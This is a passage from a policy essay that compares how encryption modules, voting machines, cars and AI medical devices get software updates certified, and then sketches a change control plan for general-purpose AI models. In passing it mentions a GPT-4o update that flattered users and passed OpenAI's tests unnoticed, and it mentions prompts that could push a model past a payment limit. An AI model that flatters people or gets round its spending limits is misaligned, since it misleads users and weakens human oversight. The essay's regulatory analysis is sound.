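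The next major change took longer. The commissioners adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines on 10 February 2021, according to EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). Hart InterCivic (2025) reports that on 7 July 2025 its Verity Vanguard became the first system certified to that version, almost four years and five months after adoption. Testing took only part of that time, since laboratories first had to qualify under the new guidelines and manufacturers had to design machines to meet them. States then add their own approval, and Texas was the sixth to approve the Vanguard, according to Hart InterCivic's *Voting System Providers Look to the Future as EAC Approves VVSG 2.0*.

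The EAC can approve a "de minimis" change without another full round of testing. Such a change does not materially alter a system's reliability, functions or operation. An example is replacing a discontinued part with an equivalent. The manufacturer describes the change to a laboratory, and the EAC can approve it if the laboratory agrees that it is minor. Since 2019 the EAC has also allowed this for some software changes.

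Georgia's experience in 2020 shows why "minor" is hard to define for software. A few weeks before the November election, officials found that the state's touchscreens sometimes failed to display some candidates in a crowded Senate race. The manufacturer changed the software, a laboratory tested it and judged the change de minimis, and the state reinstalled the software on tens of thousands of machines. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist testifying for voters suing the state, criticised the tests as cursory. He was concerned that the laboratory had checked whether the fix worked but had not properly checked whether it had broken anything else.

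Slow certification has probably done less harm in elections than in encryption. Systems certified to the older guidelines keep their certificates, elections take place on known dates, and most American voters now use paper ballots that officials can recount by hand. But old software accumulates. The Associated Press reported in 2019 that most US election offices were using Windows 7 or older, months before Microsoft ended free security updates for Windows 7.

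### Certifying how a carmaker handles updates

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. A car that downloads new software every month could soon differ from the one the authority approved. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, deals with this by making the manufacturer's update process subject to approval too. It works in three steps:

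1. The manufacturer sets up a system for developing, checking, recording and delivering updates. The authority, or a technical service it appoints, audits the system and issues a certificate of compliance, as the Dutch authority explains in RDW's *Software updates*.
2. The manufacturer can give the software behind each regulated function an identification number. UL Solutions' *Software update management systems according UNECE R156* uses steering as its example. UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering, so the number starts with "RX79" and continues with a code for the software version.
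3. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects the car's approval. If it does, the authority has to check the change and extend the approval. If not, the manufacturer can release the update and keep a record.

A repair to the music player can go out the same day, but a change to how the car steers itself may need approval first. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the rules cover both workshop and remote updates. For remote updates, the car must be in a safe state, its owner must be told about the update, and a failed installation must not leave the car unusable.

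The weakness is in the third step, where the manufacturer decides which updates the authority checks. The manufacturer may underestimate a change, as Boeing's engineers did with the software on the 737 MAX. Auditors can confirm that engineers have a procedure for assessing updates, but engineers can follow it and still misjudge an update.

### The Tesla recall and whether it worked

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars without advance government approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates problems later. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. Tesla had certified them itself. NHTSA opened an audit of that decision the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

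Manufacturers can also send out software updates without asking permission. But if a car has a safety defect, they must recall it, and the repair can be a remote update. The best-known case involves Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering within a lane and controlling speed while the driver supervises.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes an investigation of 956 crashes. Investigators excluded about half, for instance because Autopilot was off or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145 it left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In at least 13 fatal crashes, drivers apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen.

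Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023, 18 months after NHTSA had begun this stage of the investigation. The remote update made warnings larger on some models, checked drivers' attention more strictly, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. By 1 May 2024, less than five months later, Tesla had reported repairing 1.82 million of the 2.03 million cars, and by July 2025 the total was 2.00 million, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

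NHTSA soon doubted that the repair was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened a new inquiry that April, cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. The agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), adds that one part of the fix, which changed how drivers switched Autopilot on, was off by default and could be turned on or off while driving. It also reports that when the camera that watches the driver was covered, testers found no difference between the updated and older software in when the warnings began.

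The test result is stronger evidence than the crashes. Twenty crashes among nearly two million cars could be better or worse than before, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. Even that comparison could mislead if people who install updates late also drive differently. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

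In the letter, NHTSA also asked about two other updates, meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. Tesla had released them outside the recall, although NHTSA had already raised related problems. NHTSA (2026) is again examining the timing, purpose and safety effects of earlier updates in another investigation, into how Tesla's more advanced driving software handles poor visibility. The regulator is working out what changed and why after the updates were released, as outsiders must when a chatbot is updated without notice.

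A more recent recall raises the same doubt. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 for cars that drove past stopped school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was fully installed. Recalls by remote update can also go well. Quartz's *NHTSA closes Tesla power steering probe* (2026) reports that the agency closed an investigation into about 376,000 Teslas after a software fix for their power steering.

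Harmless cases can take just as long to settle. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, and it closed the investigation in July 2026 because it had found little danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Certifying versions or certifying processes

| System | Wait before an update | Safety cost of waiting | What the regulator sees | What people can undo |
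|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (FIPS 140) | Often six months or more, unless a patch-first rule applies | Known holes stay open | Test evidence on one version | The update, but not a theft of data |
| US voting machines | Short for minor changes, many months for a new system | Old software stays in use | Test evidence on one version, and proposals for small changes | A wrong count, if there are paper ballots |
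| Cars under UN Regulation No. 156 | None, unless the update affects approval | Low for routine fixes | The update process, its records, and changes that affect approval | The update, but not a crash |
| US cars | None | None from waiting, but a bad update can harm people until someone notices | Crash reports, recalls, and answers to its questions | The update, but not a crash |

Certifying a version produces a precise claim that anyone can check later: this code passed these tests. The claim is also fragile, because one changed line can put a product outside it. Certifying a process covers versions that do not exist yet, but gives weaker evidence about any one of them. A manufacturer with excellent procedures can still release a bad update. (US law on medical devices offers something in between, in which the regulator approves a list of future changes along with the device.)

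Spot checks would make process certification more reliable. Suppose a manufacturer wrongly labels ten updates a year as too minor to need approval. If the authority retests a random 5% of the updates labelled minor, and a retest always exposes the error, it has about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the ten. If it retests 20%, the chance rises to about 89%. The checks give the manufacturer a reason to label updates honestly without delaying any release.

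### What carries over to AI models

The main obstacle to certifying AI models the way cryptographic modules are certified is that a model has no complete specification to test against. An encryption algorithm has one correct output for each key and message, so a laboratory can check the module's output against it. The laboratory can't try every key, but the code follows the same steps whichever key it receives, so a sample of correct outputs is good evidence about the rest.

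There is no such list of correct answers for a chatbot talking to a grieving widower. Two careful readers of OpenAI's Model Spec could disagree about whether a particular reply complies with it. Good answers to a thousand questions are also weaker evidence that the next answer will be good, because a model may respond very differently to a slightly different question.

Minor changes are also hard to identify in an AI model. An engineer who repairs one function in an encryption module can usually show which other functions the repair affects. Further training can alter a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the purpose of the training. Tests can miss such changes, as OpenAI's did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people. A de minimis route for AI would therefore have to depend on how the model behaves before and after the update, whatever the developer meant to change.

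FedRAMP's distinction between repairs and new functions carries over better to AI models. If a developer discovers that its chatbot gives suicidal teenagers dangerous advice, it should be able to install a fix that evening and send its evidence to the regulator afterwards. It should still run its usual safety tests on the fix, since repairing one behaviour can damage another. If the developer wants to let the chatbot start making payments, the regulator could require approval first.

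Identification numbers like those for car software would also help, since a model's name alone does not show which version someone used. A regulator could require a separate number for each regulated function of an AI product, such as detecting signs of suicidal intent, and a new number whenever an update changes how that function performs.

Developers can usually restore an earlier version of a model that runs on their own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rule on AI updates could therefore require them to keep the last approved version ready, though that would not work for models people have already downloaded. The recalls also suggest that restoring or repairing a model shouldn't close a case. Someone outside the company needs to test whether the harmful behaviour has stopped, with data on how many people used the model as well as how many complained.

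Full certification of each version could still work for the ordinary software around a model. For example, it is difficult to test whether a model always obeys the €50 limit on payments by AI agents, because someone may find prompts that get it to make a larger payment. A small program that sits between the model and the bank and rejects any payment above €50 is much easier to test. That program has a complete specification, rarely needs to change, and could keep its certificate while the developer replaces the model behind it every month.

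## Can a regulator approve future updates in advance?

A regulator can approve future updates in advance if the maker can describe each change and commit to a test that the new version must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved such plans for AI medical devices since 2023, but few makers use them. Nobody can list every new ability of a general-purpose model beforehand, but a plan could set limits on its test results and require a full review of any version that exceeds them.

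### One review for a product that keeps changing

The FDA reviews a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker could improve with every new batch of scans.

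Most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the slower "De Novo" route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that, for AI devices authorised in 2024, the median wait was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would make about eight flagship releases in 151 days and nearly 20 in 372 days.

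The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, and their makers file a supplement for each change that affects safety or effectiveness. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, count 53,315 supplements for 1,678 such devices of all kinds, about 32 each. A maker can avoid filing supplements by leaving its software unchanged, but the software may then perform worse as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

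### Pre-Cert: approving the developer

In July 2017 the FDA began testing a way to approve software developers instead of reviewing each product in full. Nine companies joined the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* lists the four steps of the model:

1. The FDA appraises the company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence".
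2. It decides whether a particular product needs a review before sale.
3. If so, it carries out a shorter review than usual.
4. The company and the FDA monitor how the product performs in use.

The first step, appraising the company, resembles the audits of carmakers' update processes in Europe. FDA staff tested whether this appraisal could replace part of a product review by re-examining old applications and comparing mock Pre-Cert applications with ordinary De Novo reviews. Short summaries of an appraisal raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. The first appraisals were also too vague to support decisions, because the FDA had not fixed the criteria beforehand. It eventually collected 250 possible measures, including complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw a release.

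The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes other problems the law caused. An agency needs clearance from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more companies, so the FDA limited the pilot to nine. It could formally use the new approach only for De Novo applications, which left it few products to test. A De Novo decision also sets rules for any company's later devices of the same type, so the FDA could not limit the pilot's rules to its participants. The FDA also could not require the companies to provide the extra information it wanted.

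The FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was impractical under existing law and that Congress would have to create new powers. At least one expert had warned the agency of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

New powers would not have solved every problem, because the FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company may write and test its code carefully and still sell a program that misses skin cancer on dark skin. The agency could not yet say which low-risk devices would need only an appraisal.

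### What a change control plan contains

Three months after that report, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. Under section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in December 2022, the agency can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The section covers every type of device. Officials stressed in the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional.

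The agency's current advice on plans for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the three parts of a plan:

- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes, how often the maker expects to make them, and whether they will reach every device or only some hospitals or patients. It also states whether staff will make them or the software will update itself.
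- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the scores that count as a pass and the conditions for returning to the previous version.
- The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, both separately and in combination.

The protocol matters most, because the maker must commit to a pass mark before it sees any results. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one, which helps expose a series of small declines. If a version fails, the maker must record the failure and withhold the update. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

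The FDA gives hypothetical examples of changes that a plan would and would not cover:

| Device | Covered by its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps detection within a set margin | Claiming to predict an emergency before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
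| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with one condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the plan lists the update, but the maker departs from the plan by changing the test. When a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. A plan cannot extend a device beyond its intended use, and most changes to the plan need a new application.

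The law also limits the use of unreviewed updates in approving other products. A rival that wants to show its product is equivalent must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### Fibresolve: one update from start to finish

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors have to distinguish this disease from more than 200 similar ones. When scans are inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which is occasionally fatal. The FDA authorised Fibresolve and its change control plan in 2024.

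Version 1 analyses only a CT scan of the chest. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes account of the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air they can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the program falls back on version 1. In Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, researchers including some from the maker, IMVARIA, describe what the plan had fixed in advance:

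- the type of change the company could make
- the same minimum scores as for version 1, which were to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly rule it out in more than 80% of the others
- a separation between training and test data, so that no patient appeared in both
- a rule that version 2 must not be worse than version 1 by 10 percentage points or more, after allowing for statistical uncertainty

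The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that supported the original authorisation. Surgeons had taken tissue from nearly 95% of them, so the reference diagnoses were unusually reliable.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correctly ruled out, of 217 patients without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

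Version 2 passed. The statistical range for the first difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so even its lower end was well inside the limit. But the study did not show that version 2 was better, because gains this small could easily be due to chance. On the 137 high-quality scans that best match the program's intended use, version 2 found one more patient out of 40.

The 10-point rule is fairly lenient. With the same uncertainty, a version about five points worse at finding the disease could also have passed. The fixed minimum scores and the comparison with the original device guard against such losses adding up over several updates.

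Reusing the same patients made the comparison quick and fair, since both versions faced identical cases. However, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not an independent test on new patients. The data came from 2005 to 2018, so the results provide little evidence about newer scanners. A company that reuses one test set for many updates may also end up choosing versions that happen to suit those 300 patients.

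The researchers argue that an update like this could have taken years under the old rules, but they do not report how long this one took. Under the plan, IMVARIA did not need another FDA review, but it still had to build and test the new model. The results appeared in July 2026, at least a year and a half after the authorisation.

### How many makers use these plans?

Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They also looked for four recommended elements: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Public records showed all four for 72% of the plans. The other plans may contain the missing elements, but patients and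 doctors cannot check this from public records.

Almarie and colleagues report a much higher rate for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The different years do not explain the gap very well. If both counts were right, only 15 plans would remain for the more than 600 devices authorised in 2023 and 2025, a rate of about 2%. Uptake would have had to rise sharply in 2024 and then fall back just after the FDA finalised its advice.

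A third count makes it more likely that the results differ because the teams used different methods. Carvalho and colleagues found only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024, fewer than Almarie's team found in 2024 alone. Almarie's team read the FDA's summary of each device by hand, while Dabek's used the agency's databases. Almarie's team may have found plans that the databases missed, or counted mentions that the other teams would have excluded. The total numbers of devices also differ. Dabek's 794 devices average about 265 a year, and the FDA may have added devices to its 2024 list after Almarie's team consulted it in May 2025. Without a device-by-device comparison, the safest conclusion is that a small minority of AI devices have plans.

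Nobody has established why the figure is low. Dabek's team attributes it to "unidentified barriers" and notes that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans. Almarie's team suggests that makers are unsure how to manage changing models under such new rules, which is plausible, but the team did not ask any makers.

Other explanations fit the same figures. Some companies may not expect to make a change large enough to need a new application, so a plan would be useless to them. Others may prefer a "special" 510(k), a short application for changes to a company's own device that the FDA aims to decide within 30 days. Twenty of the AI devices authorised in 2024 used that route. Companies may also be reluctant to reveal to competitors what they intend to build, or to risk breaking the law by departing from their own plan.

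Researchers could test some of these explanations by counting the repeat applications for changes that a plan could have covered. Makers would be missing an opportunity if there were many, but low uptake might not be a problem if there were few.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. The provider must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act specifically exempts changes that the provider settled at the first assessment and described in its technical documentation.

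The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A hospital software company might only have to write "we will retrain the model every three months on new patient data", or it might also have to state how much the accuracy could change. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so it is unclear how large a fall would affect compliance. Carvalho and colleagues contrast this vagueness with the FDA's advice on which changes a plan can cover.

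The vagueness matters more because providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, carry out the assessment themselves, so they could write a very broad plan without any outsider approving it. The same uncertainty affects older systems. The Act exempts these until their design changes significantly, and under a recital, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

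Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Khan and Saeed wrote in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (September 2026) that supporting guidance was still evolving.

They also point out a difficulty for products built on someone else's model. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks patients by urgency and runs on another developer's general-purpose model. If that developer retrains the model, the program may start ranking patients differently even though neither the company nor the hospital has changed it. The company's plan can cover such a change only if the developer agrees to announce updates or keep the old version running.

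### A plan for a general-purpose model

No regulator has yet tried either approach on a general-purpose model itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, by June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. The EU's rule on substantial modification applies only to high-risk systems.

A regulator could still borrow the main parts of the FDA's plans. Suppose it has fully reviewed an assistant that adults use for advice, writing and programming, and that a slower body has already decided which risks are acceptable. A plan for later versions might look like this, with made-up figures:

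| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining to improve accuracy or tone, faster or cheaper versions, and repairs. Making payments, using new tools or serving children would need a new review. |
| Tests | A tester whom the developer did not choose runs secret, regularly replaced tests on the exact version, and compares it with the first approved version and the latest one. |
| Limits | The assistant misses no more than 5% of simulated users with suicidal intent, endorses no more than 3% of plainly bad ideas, and completes no more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. |
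| Rollback | The developer keeps the last approved version ready and restores it within a day if a limit is broken in use. |
| Notice | Each update gets its own number and a public summary of what changed. Business customers can keep the old version for 60 days. |

A version that met every limit could go on sale immediately. If the tests took five days, they would fit into the roughly 35 days between OpenAI's flagship releases.

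The plan would need a rule on repeat tests. If the plan had 40 limits, and a sound version had a 1% chance of failing each by chance, about a third of sound versions would fail at least one. But unlimited repeats would let bad versions through. A version with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The FDA's approach of finding the cause of a failure before allowing another attempt would help with both problems.

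The table's first row is the weakest part of the plan. A device maker can say in advance that it will support two more smartphones, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what the next round of training will produce. In the FDA's example of the intensive-care monitor, the maker discovers after retraining that its model can predict emergencies, and must submit a new application before it can advertise this. That works because doctors rely on the uses a device maker states, whereas chatbot users don't wait for the developer to advertise an ability. If a new version is good at writing personalised scams, criminals could be using it the same day.

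Limits on measured behaviour answer much of this objection, because they apply whatever the developer meant to change. Suppose a company retrains its assistant to handle spreadsheets better, and the new version completes 35% of the hacking tasks. That exceeds the 20% limit, so the new version needs a full review, even though nobody predicted the new skill or listed it in the plan.

The plan would save little time if most new models exceeded its limits. That would probably happen if the regulator set each developer's ability limits just above that developer's last model, since companies usually release a flagship because it can do more. The regulator could instead set every developer's limits at the level of the most capable model it had fully reviewed from any developer. At the recent pace of new highs on Epoch AI's general index, that would mean about seven full reviews a year, compared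 with about 19 flagship releases from OpenAI and Anthropic alone. However, a general index is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, and two equally capable models can have very different safeguards, so every version would still have to pass the safety tests.

Scores also depend on the software around a model, as GPT-6 Astra's puzzle results showed, so a limit on dangerous abilities should apply to the best result testers can get. The rollback row would not work for a model that people can download, so each new version of such a model would need a full review before release.

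The hardest cases are behaviours that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's launch checks in April 2025 included no specific test for flattery, so a plan based on those checks would have let through that month's GPT-4o update. A few expert testers did sense a problem with the update. A plan could let such testers hold a release for a week while someone investigates, and the regulator could then add a flattery test for every later version.
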